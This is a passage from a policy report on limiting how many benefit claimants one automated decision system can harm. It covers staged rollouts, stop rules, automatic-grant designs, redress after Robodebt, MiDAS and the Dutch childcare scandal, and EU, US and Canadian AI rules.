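Here v is the number of claims the scheme decides each day, m is the model's share of them, d is the proportion of the model's decisions with the defect, and t is the delay in days.

Suppose a scheme handles 1,000 claims a day, a defect affects 10% of the model's decisions, reviewers sample 2% of those decisions, and the defect continues for 30 days after they draw the first defective case. If the model decides every claim, the defect reaches about 3,050 people (50 before that case is drawn and 3,000 during the delay). If the model decides 5% of claims, it reaches about 200 (50 before and 150 during). But reviewers then take ten days on average to draw the first defective case, compared with half a day when the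 model decides every claim.

The agency can remove that drawback without hiring anyone by keeping reviews at 20 a day, the number a 2% sample requires at full use. While the model decided only 50 claims a day, reviewers would cover 40% of its work, draw the first defective case in half a day and hold the exposure to about 153.

At full use, the delay accounts for nearly all of the exposure. Cutting it from 30 days to three would reduce the number of people exposed from 3,050 to 350, while doubling the sample would spare only 25 people. These figures are averages and hold only if reviewers recognise the defect the first time they see it.

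The designs below affect different parts of the formula or reduce the harm to each person counted. Agencies have used several of them, but apparently no one has run a controlled test of any.

| Design | What it limits | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The model's share while it is new | A good model helps people later | In use at HMRC |
| Ceiling on one model's share | The model's share permanently | More staff or more systems | Tried for Medicare contractors; only an idea for models |
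| Automatic grants only | Refusals by software | A harder manual queue; wrongful grants | In use in New Zealand |
| A person decides each reduction or refusal | Refusals that nobody has examined | Staff time | In use in New Zealand and Canada |
| Payment during review | Harm to each person | Overpayments | In use at HMRC |
| Preset stop rule | The delay | False alarms | New Zealand has one for rebuilding its model |
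| Return to the previous version | The delay | Keeping the old version ready | HMRC managed a partial return |

### HMRC's two rollouts

HMRC's search for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad began slowly. Weekly figures from the National Audit Office show that HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, or fewer than 300 a week. It then expanded the search quickly and opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October 2025.

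The slow start gave little protection because HMRC expanded before it had any results. Claimants had a month to reply to HMRC's letter. The first decisions on these cases came in October, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), but the expansion had started in mid-September.

Across the whole rollout, 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland turned out to be eligible. If these claimants were spread evenly over time, the first 2,000 enquiries included about 70 of them, of whom some 63 were eligible. Looking at that group separately would have been enough to show that something was wrong with the matching in Northern Ireland.

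By July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible, slightly more than in April. If it had stayed at 300 enquiries a week until the end of October, it would have suspended payments to about 2,400 eligible people instead. But it might have noticed the problem later, because fewer people would have phoned or gone to the press.

HMRC had also run a pilot with 3,656 enquiries, but a pilot can't reveal problems caused by later changes. For the rollout, HMRC dropped the payroll check and lengthened the letter. The search also covered the previous five years of travel instead of 12 months, a change HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the matching more likely to flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

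HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a limit of 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. That makes f equal to 1 in the formula, so the checks should catch the first defective case. HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, more than twice as many as those limits would have allowed, so it must have expanded well beyond them.

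At that point HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new cases. Marks reports that almost half of these claimants were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. It is too early to compare these rates, because eligible and ineligible cases close at different speeds. In the first rollout, ineligible claimants made up 8% of the cases closed by the end of December, but 41% of those closed by the end of February. HMRC would learn more by following everyone whose enquiry began in the same week until it had decided all of their cases.

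### Stop rules and a way back

HMRC realised around mid-October 2025 that it had to act, but it kept opening enquiries until the end of the month, including enquiries into 5,240 people in the week of 20 October. If those people were typical, about 3,200 of them were eligible.

A preset stop rule specifies what will trigger a pause, so that nobody has to persuade others to pause during a crisis. Phone calls were one possible trigger. A rule to pause when weekly calls exceeded 10% of open enquiries would have taken effect in the week beginning 29 September, after about 9,600 enquiries, and spared roughly 8,700 eligible claimants. A 9% rule would have taken effect in the third week, after fewer than 1,000 enquiries.

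Choosing a threshold in advance is harder than choosing one with hindsight. HMRC would have needed to know how many calls a sound rollout produces, and it had no targets for claimants' experience. Somebody also needs the authority to enforce the rule, and HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the intervention.

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the country's public accident insurance, has a preset rule for when to rebuild the model that automatically accepts straightforward claims. Staff check about 650 of those acceptances each week. According to ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), which includes internal reviews of the software, consultants advised rebuilding the model if checks found more than 30 wrongful grants per 20,000 claims. By October 2019, staff had found seven wrongful grants in 37,000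 claims, and the worst 20,000 had contained five.

That rule suits a model that slowly goes out of date, but it would take too long to detect a sudden fault. If staff check a fraction f of cases and the rule is triggered when they find k defective ones, about k/f will have occurred by then. ACC's 650 checks cover roughly 1.7% of its automatic acceptances, so about 1,800 wrongful grants would occur before staff found 31. A rule triggered by finding five in any four weeks would detect the fault after only about 300. At the error rate ACC has recorded, it would give a false alarm less than once a century.

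An agency that decides to stop using a model needs an earlier process or version to go back to. HMRC could restore its payroll check only in a simpler form, and only after training its temporary staff to use it. An older version can also be wrong, for instance if the law has changed since, as it did for VA's burial claims.

ACC can reduce its model's share more easily, because a threshold controls how many claims the software accepts. ACC adjusted the threshold several times around the Covid-19 lockdown in 2020 without changing the model. But every claim the software stops accepting goes to staff, so a stop rule needs a workable plan for deciding those claims by hand.

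### Paying people while the agency checks

In the first rollout, HMRC suspended payments on the day it opened an enquiry. It had some reason to, because 61% of the people it contacted in the pilot had been ineligible. Since March 2026, it has given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments, and those who don't reply get another month before it makes a final decision.

The change costs little. Families on Child Benefit have 1.7 children on average and would receive just under £40 a week at 2026–27 rates. If HMRC had paid for one more month in the first rollout, about £1.6 million would have gone to the 9,300 ineligible claimants, less than 3% of the £60 million it says the rollout saved. About £2.5 million would have reached eligible claimants without interruption.

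Paying everyone until a final decision would have cost more. HMRC took until January or February to settle most of the ineligible cases, and four months of payments would have come to over £6 million. Suspending only people who fail to reply costs less, but eligible people could still lose payments if the letter is confusing or goes to an old address.

Continued payment can't help a new applicant like Ruth, who isn't receiving any yet, but an interim benefit can. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Results* describes an automated system that has used veterans' online disability applications to determine eligibility for a mental health benefit since October 2022. The benefit covers treatment and prescriptions for up to two years, or until the department grants the disability claim. Veterans can therefore start treatment while officials decide the disability claim, and a benefit granted by mistake ends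 within two years.

### A ceiling on one model's share

A staged rollout limits exposure only until the model decides every claim. A permanent cap on the model's share of claims would ensure that some are always decided without it. Similarly, international banking standards generally limit a bank's exposure to one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital, so that a single failure shouldn't bring the bank down.

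The bank's limit depends on how much loss it can absorb. For a benefit agency, the closest equivalent to capital is its capacity to correct mistakes. In the two-state scheme described earlier, the model made 62,000 errors in a bad year, but the appeals system could handle only 10,000. If officials decided the remaining claims, with independent errors on 5% of them, the agency would have to limit the model to just under 9% of claims to keep a bad year's errors within 10,000. In an ordinary year, though, the scheme would make about 4,700 errors instead of 2,000, which would be hard to justify if bad years are rarer than the agency fears.

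Medicare has tried to limit how much of its claims work one company can hold. Justia's *National Government Services, Inc. v. United States* (2019) recounts that CMS decided in 2010 that no contractor could have more than 26% of the national workload for Medicare's hospital and medical insurance, and no group of affiliated companies more than 40%. CMS could make exceptions to keep the service running. According to extracts from the ruling published by GovForum, CMS wanted to protect claims operations in case a company with many contracts failed, and to preserve competition among contractors. A federal appeals court ruled against the policy on competition grounds.

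The Medicare ceiling limited dependence on any one company, but the contractors used shared claims software. CMS now plans, in its *Statement of Objectives*, to replace those systems with a single platform that decides claims in near real time. A ceiling on models would have to count products built on the same underlying model as one model, as the banking rule groups connected borrowers. It would also need to survive a challenge from a supplier that had reached its limit.

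### Automatic grants, with staff deciding the rest

Software can decide most claims without refusing any. ACC has worked this way since September 2018. Before then, staff handled about two million claims a year by hand, and ACC's *Claims approval process* says about 96% were straightforward.

The software combines statistical scores with fixed rules. ACC used 12 million anonymised claims lodged between 2010 and 2016 to build a model that estimates the probability that a claim will be accepted. A separate score measures the claim's complexity. The software accepts a claim if both scores are within ACC's limits and otherwise holds it for staff. ACC's *Claims approval privacy impact assessment* says that only a staff member can decline a claim. In the first year, the software accepted 1.18 million claims.

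Under this design, if a faulty update made back injuries look doubtful, the software would hold those claims instead of refusing them. Claimants would wait longer but still get a decision from a person. The rule has to cover partial refusals too. VA's burial software paid for the funeral but refused the transport costs, and a family could easily mistake that for a complete grant.

Held claims can overwhelm staff, as ACC found. It first set its limits so that the software would accept 70% of ordinary claims, which left roughly 13,000 a week for staff. According to the first review, this put "considerable pressure" on the team and affected its performance. ACC relaxed the limits after four weeks and again in early 2019, when the software reached 90% and the weekly total for staff fell to about 4,300. The checks had shown that the automatic decisions were accurate, so relaxing the limits was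 reasonable, but a less careful agency under the same pressure could do so without that evidence. By December 2020 ACC's target was 95%, and its reviewers advised against lowering the required probability any further.

The manual queue also becomes harder. Of 100 typical ACC claims, 96 were straightforward and four were not. If the software accepts 90 of the straightforward claims, staff review the remaining ten, and the share of difficult claims they handle rises from 4% to 40%. Each claim takes longer on average, and staff who see many doubtful claims may start to suspect a claim just because the software held it.

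Nobody has shown that this happened at ACC. The first review reports that the average approval time for simple claims fell from 14 hours to about 12.5, but it gives no waiting times or refusal rates for the claims that staff decided. It shows acceptance rates of around 90% for every ethnic group, so the slower queue did not fall mainly on one of them. If an agency also cut its staff in proportion to the automated work, it would have no spare staff when the software held more claims than usual. RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018) reports that a senior ACC manager did not rule out job cuts.

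ACC's results would be difficult to repeat in disability insurance, where agencies refuse many more claims. If a scheme grants 40% of claims, software that can grant claims but not refuse them leaves at least 60% for officials. Wrongful grants also matter more when payments continue for years. At the rate ACC's checks found, only about 220 of its first 1.18 million automatic acceptances would be wrongful. But a mistaken disability award of $1,500 a month that lasted 20 months could leave someone with a $30,000 debt. An agency that relies on automatic grants therefore needs to decide in advance whether honest claimants will have to repay mistaken awards.

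Canada considered a much broader version for veterans. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Automatic Approval of Disability Benefits* (2019) describes a Liberal Party commitment to automatically approve the most common applications, including those for depression and arthritis. The estimated cost was $194 million to $199 million a year, excluding administrative costs and any increase in claims.

Veterans Affairs Canada's staff decide every disability application, with help from an AI summary of the file. According to the department's *Claim Summary Tool*, an official can approve a claim from the summary but has to review the whole file if the summary doesn't support approval. This rule protects against omissions in the summary much better than having an official sign off on the software's recommendation.

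### Do the limits keep people waiting?

A staged rollout makes people in a long queue wait longer if the model would have sped up their claims. Suppose the model in the 1,000-claims-a-day scheme would shorten each person's wait by 30 days. A 5% stage lasting 40 days, long enough on average to find and stop the 10% defect, would leave 38,000 other people with the longer wait. That is 1.14 million extra days of waiting to spare 2,850 people a wrong decision, or 400 days for each person spared. If the model had only a one-in-five chance of containing such a defect, the figure would rise to 2,000 days.

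A wrongful denial can easily cost someone 400 days of income, and a person who gives up may never receive anything. But 2,000 days is hard to justify if most of the errors are small or easy to reverse. The objection is therefore strong against a slow rollout of every kind of decision, but much weaker against limits on refusals alone. Letting the model grant claims at full volume would shorten the wait for people whose claims it approved and free officials to decide the rest.

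The agency can also shorten the stage. At 20 reviews a day, reviewers have a 95% chance of drawing at least one case with a defect that affects 1% of the model's determinations within 15 days. If they then need only three days to confirm a problem, the stage lasts 18 days instead of 40, and about 17,000 people wait instead of 38,000.

Hiring more staff can reduce waits without handing decisions to software. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Disability benefit processing times* puts the average for a first application at 39.7 weeks in 2021–22 and 20.2 weeks in 2023–24, after the department hired people and improved its procedures. Twenty weeks is still a long wait, and a government that limits automation without paying for more staff has chosen to let claimants wait longer.

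## How are mass errors put right?

Stopping a faulty system protects future claimants, but the people it has already harmed need their money back, and often compensation for what happened while they were without it. Repayment and compensation took years after three large failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In each case, a government demanded money from people who owed nothing or far less than it demanded.

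### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia pays its main working-age benefits every fortnight and reduces them when the claimant earns money. From July 2015 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system spread a person's recorded income evenly over a period, then compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

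For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights, but averaging her earnings over the year credits her with $1,000 in each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the calculation produces a false overpayment of $6,500. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, says fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had the stable income that averaging assumed.

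The department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or their explanation was unsatisfactory, it raised a debt, usually with no human involved. It also added a 10% "recovery fee" to the debt (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). Before Robodebt, compliance officers had reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often asked employers for evidence.

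The software applied a fixed rule as designed, but the rule was wrong. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that the law required using actual fortnightly income. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation, but the Cabinet proposal soon afterwards said none was required and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the social services minister had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the advice had changed. He has rejected the finding.

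Officials applying the same rule by hand would have made the same mistake, but much more slowly. According to Carney, automation increased the number of debts raised from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The court counts A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 paid A$751 million. Carney gives almost the same sum of money but counts 526,000 people and 794,000 debts, so Carney and the court may define an affected person differently.

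### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began processing unemployment claims in October 2013. It was also a fixed-rule system and could spread an employer's quarterly wage report evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with tax records. If the result conflicted with a claimant's own reports, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. After ten days without a reply, it could issue a finding of fraud.

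Managers had chosen to let software make these findings without staff involvement. State law set the penalty at up to four times the disputed sum. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the fully automatic findings stopped that August.

The state later reviewed about 22,000 findings made with no human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. It then began reviewing other cases, most of which had some staff involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, out of about 28,000 from 2013 to 2015. If that rate held for the rest, the two reviews together found roughly 34,000 wrong determinations. The reversal rate may have been lower in the second review because staff prevented some errors, but the two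 sets of cases could also have differed in other ways.

### What did the Dutch risk model contribute?

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their entitlement later. For years it read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €500 of her own share could have to repay all of it. Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. They refused payment plans to many families they had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

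The tax authority's statistical risk model had a narrower role. From 2013 it ranked applications by how likely they seemed to be incorrect, and officials checked those with the highest scores. It did not set the amount a parent had to repay. But the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an input, and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the officials who checked the applications received no explanation of the scores.

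The model therefore influenced which parents faced a very harsh rule. If officials had picked files at random, the rule would still have ruined families, but probably fewer without Dutch nationality. Under a proportionate rule, a mistaken high score might have caused a parent some paperwork and a delay. It remains unclear how many victims came to officials' attention through the model and how many through tip-offs or group investigations.

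One of the tax authority's own legal advisers warned in March 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the handling of the same case that August. The highest administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as tax officials, and the government resigned in January 2021.

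| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated error | Treating average income as actual income | Inferring fraud from averaged wages or silence | Reclaiming a whole benefit over a small fault |
| Kind of system | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Officials applying a legal rule, with a statistical score choosing some cases |
| Reach | About 433,000 people | About 34,000 wrong findings | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
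| Clear warning | Late 2014, before launch | By April 2015 | By March 2017 |
| Stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| Cost | More than A$2.4 billion | At least US$40.8 million | More than €5 billion |
| State of redress | Individual payments due from mid-2028 | Refunds from 2017, settlement in 2022 | Still assessing individual losses in 2025 |

The stopping dates show when the main practice ended, but some parts lasted longer. Kyrou, for example, dates Robodebt's final end to June 2020.

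The cost figures cover different things. The A$2.4 billion total in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) appears to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before collecting them. Refunds and settlements come to roughly A$1.4 billion. The Michigan figure covers only refunds and one settlement, and the Dutch figure is a rough minimum for the whole compensation effort.

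### Why did appeals repair so little?

A successful appeal usually corrects one determination and leaves the system that produced it running. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the first tier of Australia's appeals tribunal questioned income averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The department never used its right to challenge the adverse ones at the second tier, which usually published its decisions.

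Carney, then a part-time tribunal member, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The department concluded it had no grounds to challenge his decision, didn't mention it in later cases and went on averaging. In May 2018, an internal recommendation advised against challenging another decision, warning that a challenge would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a judge's view that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding these decisions or testing them in court.

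Agencies can also avoid a ruling by giving the person who sues what she wants. After Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero before a judge could rule on averaging. In a second test case, the government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful.

Most people never appealed. Carney estimates that one in 2,000 debts reached the tribunal. Kyrou's counts suggest about one in 1,500 if the decisions that accepted averaging are included. A tribunal also could not have heard hundreds of thousands of appeals within a reasonable time.

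Dutch parents appealed to the courts, but this didn't help them because the highest administrative court shared the tax authority's mistaken reading of the law until 2019.

Australia has since replaced its tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law and can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must inform ministers of systemic problems. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal when he spoke, is confident that these powers would have led the tribunal to tackle averaging by March 2017. Carney objects that a systemic error still comes to light only if enough people appeal. Robodebt supports Kyrou's view, since hundreds of cases reached the tribunal and the department could ignore them because few outsiders knew about them. Carney's objection is much stronger for errors that claimants can't see, such as a hospital record missing from a summary.

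### Refunds, class actions and inquiries

The Australian government repaid most of the money through its own refund program. Community Legal Centres Queensland (2020) put the refunds at A$721 million for 373,000 people, or about A$1,900 each, with most due to arrive by November 2020. The government also set aside almost 50,000 other debts that required no refund. Some people had to supply bank details, but they didn't have to prove that their debt was wrong.

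Most people had their money back about a year after the government conceded in court, which was fast for refunds on this scale. But the government only returned what it had taken, and paid nothing for lost interest, distress or what people had gone without. The refunds also began when a class action was already under way, so they are weak evidence of what an agency would do without outside pressure.

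That class action, in which a few people sued on behalf of everyone affected, began in November 2019, and a court approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. Services Australia, the benefits agency, calculated payments much like the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid, according to its *Robodebt class action*. The first payments came in September 2022. Before making them, the agency had to categorise everyone's debts, then find and notify those who qualified, as its *Implementation Plan for Settlement Distribution Scheme* (2021) sets out.

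The claimants' lawyers had settled without seeing many important documents. The Royal Commission, which the government set up in August 2022, made thousands of them public. The inquiry had no money to give victims, but its evidence supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was. Two victims applied to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, nearly five times the original amount.

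The Federal Court of Australia approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million for compensation and up to A$60 million for administration, and the rest is for legal costs. Victims had to register this time, and SBS News reports that about 125,000 did. They make up fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, whereas the 2020 refunds reached 373,000. Some people may have decided a small payment wasn't worth the trouble. But one objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, especially since the first settlement had not required it.

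People who registered for the robodebt settlement can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who repaid an unlawful debt, and A$1,000 for others who can show some loss. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, but requires evidence of the harm. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individual payments in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

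Assessing everyone individually much faster would be hard, because 125,000 assessments at five hours each would occupy about 350 people for a year. The Dutch government also combined the two approaches, offering recognised victims a flat €30,000 and assessing larger losses separately. Roughly 70,000 parents applied, and deciding who qualified and working out individual losses both took years.

Even compensation, the simplest redress, can reduce a recipient's current benefit if it counts as income. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Australia planned a law to exempt compensation for unlawful debts raised under robodebt from tax and income tests.

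The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its own fraud findings. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) says the refunds would exceed $20.8 million. A class action produced another $20 million, but only in autumn 2022, Bridge Michigan reports. The agency had the opposite problem during the pandemic, when it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster. Auditors later called for better human intervention and internal controls.

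Agency-led reviews can reach the most people because the agency already has their names and payment records. But an agency that denies the fault has little reason to start a review, and if it does start one, it may define the fault too narrowly. Courts and inquiries are slower, but they can pressure the agency and uncover evidence it has not disclosed. An independent check of the agency's list of affected claims could provide some of that scrutiny without another long lawsuit.

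### New Zealand's missing count

In 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended benefits and then could not say how many people it had affected. A law passed the previous year required some claimants to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The Otago Daily Times reports that the ministry fell behind in processing the replies, partly because more came on paper than it had expected. Some people lost payments while their forms were waiting.

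The known causes were the law change and the processing delays, not an AI model that wrongly judged people ineligible. An opposition politician blamed automated decision-making. The ministry had used automation to send people notifications, which may have helped create more paperwork than staff could handle.

The ministry said it could not say how many people were affected or how long the suspensions lasted because the information was in individual client files. It apologised, and the people affected have since received their money. Without a complete list, though, it is hard to see how the ministry could be sure it had found everyone.

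A simple search could have listed every payment the ministry suspended after receiving a completed form but before processing it. The search would work only if the date of receipt was recorded in a database. If the date appears only on a scanned form, somebody has to open each file.

### What a review of every affected claim needs

For each claim, the agency should record the model version, the inputs and the output. It also helps to record what the official did with the output and what the notice said. In Australia, Robodebt cases at the tribunal were not labelled as such, so the Royal Commission's staff had to identify them one by one. Another Australian system suspends the payments of jobseekers who miss their obligations, and 194,670 people faced a suspension in a single quarter. Carney reports that Deloitte reviewed that system for the government and found that the basis for its actions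 could not "be consistently documented, verified, or reconciled" with the law.

With a fixed-rule system, an agency can rerun the old rules on the stored inputs. A language model may produce a different summary the second time, and its supplier may have retired it by then, so the agency has to save the summary along with the instructions and records the model received. Keeping this material costs money and creates a privacy risk, especially with medical files, so the law should limit who can use it and for how long. The agency should not delete it while people can still seek a correction.

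The agency then needs to search for every claim that met the faulty condition. Even Robodebt's single wrong rule required careful sorting, because some debts relied entirely on averaging, others relied on it only partly, and some had been recalculated using better evidence. If the fault is in a statistical score, there may be no single condition to search for. The agency could instead run a corrected model on the stored inputs and have staff re-examine claims where the result changes. If a language model regularly left out one kind of hospital record from its summaries, the agency could search for files that contain such a record but whose summary doesn't mention it.

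Staff should also check some claims that the query did not select. Suppose a query picks 3,000 of 100,000 claims, and reviewers find no affected cases in a random sample of 300 from the rest. The fault could still affect up to about 1% of the unselected claims, or nearly 1,000 people.

Sometimes the records don't contain enough information to work out the right answer. From 2004 to 2020, Australia's benefits agency used the wrong method to allocate earnings when a pay period overlapped two benefit periods. The resulting error in each payment was usually small, and the payment could be too high or too low. Payslips often didn't show which days the person had worked, so in many cases no one could determine the correct amount. According to Carney, the government chose to legislate a A$286 million reparations scheme instead of trying to recalculate everything.

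Once the agency has a list, it needs authority to reopen those claims without an application, even after the usual deadline for appeal. Comparing Robodebt's refunds with its later registration process suggests how much this matters, although the two offered different sums under different conditions. Requiring an application would be particularly unfair if the original notice was defective, because the recipient may not know there is anything to correct.

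The agency also needs a rule for wrongful grants, because a full review can find that it overpaid some people. Someone who was issued an unlawful debt may still owe money. The Robodebt settlement includes people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected. They can still receive compensation if they show that the unlawful demand harmed them.

Suppose a software fault underpaid 6,000 people by $400 each and overpaid 4,000 by the same amount. Repaying the first group would cost $2.4 million. Recovering the $1.6 million in overpayments would take up to 4,000 separate debt cases, and some might cost more to pursue than they brought in. The agency could correct everyone's future payments but waive past overpayments that it caused, except where the claimant knew about the mistake. Taxpayers would lose money, and people who received the correct amount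 might consider the waiver unfair. But if the agency announced the waiver before the review began, claimants would have less reason to fear its letters.

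## Do existing rules address dependence on one system?

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, governments had to find and repay people who had already been harmed. Newer rules require agencies to assess an AI system before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. But under nearly all of these rules, agencies assess each system separately, checking how accurate it is, who supervises it and how people can appeal. Their duties are generally the same whether a system handles 1% of a caseload or all of it, although the same fault could harm a hundred times as many people in the second case. Financial regulators go further and treat heavy reliance on a few suppliers as a risk even if each supplier performs well.

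### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its most demanding duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including systems that help public authorities decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or whether to grant, reduce or revoke them. *Recital 58* explains that people who claim benefits usually depend on them and are in a weak position to deal with the authority. This is a reason to protect each claimant, regardless of how many others are in the same position.

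An agency that uses a high-risk system must give trained people the authority to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend it if it seems to endanger people's rights. Before first using the system, a public body must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights, identify who could be harmed, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong.

This assessment must state how often the agency will use the system, which is the closest the duties come to addressing concentration risk. But an agency could answer "40,000 claims a month" without revealing whether that was 5% of its caseload or all of it, or whether its appeals staff could cope if the system failed. The Act does consider reach when it identifies general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to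 it. But a benefits agency would count as at most one user, however many claims it processed with the model.

Some shared components are not subject to the high-risk duties. The Act mostly excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, though it covers some expert systems, so Robodebt and MiDAS would probably have fallen outside it. The European Commission also gives examples of benefit tools that don't count as evaluating eligibility. One only indicates which office or official should assess an application, and another uses anonymised data to suggest and pre-fill applications. Exempting a routing tool is sensible for a single claim, since an official can forward a misdirected application. But if the tool sent every application that mentioned spinal pain to the wrong team, thousands of people like Ruth would wait longer.

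The duties for benefit systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems meant for public authorities that are already in use on that date have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. An agency that launched a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without meeting these duties, and would have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that fixed a fault.

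The same law requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for the rights assessment. The AI Office could include a question, at least an optional one, about the share of benefits decisions that depend on the system.

### What US agencies reported in 2026

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency might conclude that a tool that only summarises medical records doesn't meet that test. The memorandum also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, which probably leaves out much of the Department of Veterans Affairs' claims automation. It doesn't bind the states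 that run Medicaid and SNAP.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists them: testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and a way for users to give feedback. VA said it had complied. It filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The State Department's inventory described no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

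Agencies also differ in which systems they call high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems, plus 110 that agencies decided were not high-impact even though they belonged to a category OMB presumes is. Formal waivers are rare, and FedScoop names the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies using one.

The inventory can't show how heavily an agency depends on one system, because a staff chatbot and a tool that prepares every disability claim would each count as one use. Even the growth in the total is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) says it rose by 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* uses a different baseline and puts the increase at 70%. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly because it changed what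 it reported. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to give consolidated information on certain widely used commercial AI, which could be a starting point for finding products that several agencies share.

Separate assessments of AI systems can miss the risk of a shared data source, as a recent audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, illustrates. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data-quality tests. All five took data from one warehouse, whose internal web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments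 by November 2026. But even with five thorough assessments, the IRS could approve each model without anyone considering what would happen if bad data in the warehouse affected all five at once.

The second memorandum, on buying AI, is meant to prevent lock-in, where an agency can't leave its supplier. It tells agencies to seek contract terms that let them move data and models elsewhere and require the supplier to pass on its knowledge. Michigan lacked that knowledge when its auditor examined the state's Medicaid contractor in 2010. Such terms make it easier to replace a bad system, but they don't limit how many claims a fault affects before the agency decides to leave.

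Dependence also weakens the first memorandum's main sanction, which is having to stop using a noncompliant tool. An agency can fairly easily retire a tool that handles a few hundred files, but if its software decides 80% of claims, switching it off would leave most claimants waiting. The agency therefore has a strong reason to declare the system compliant. OMB could make the sanction more credible by requiring such an agency to show, before expanding the system, how it would decide claims without it.

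### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers rule-based systems as well as machine learning, and decision support as well as full automation. A federal department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it launches a system. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable.

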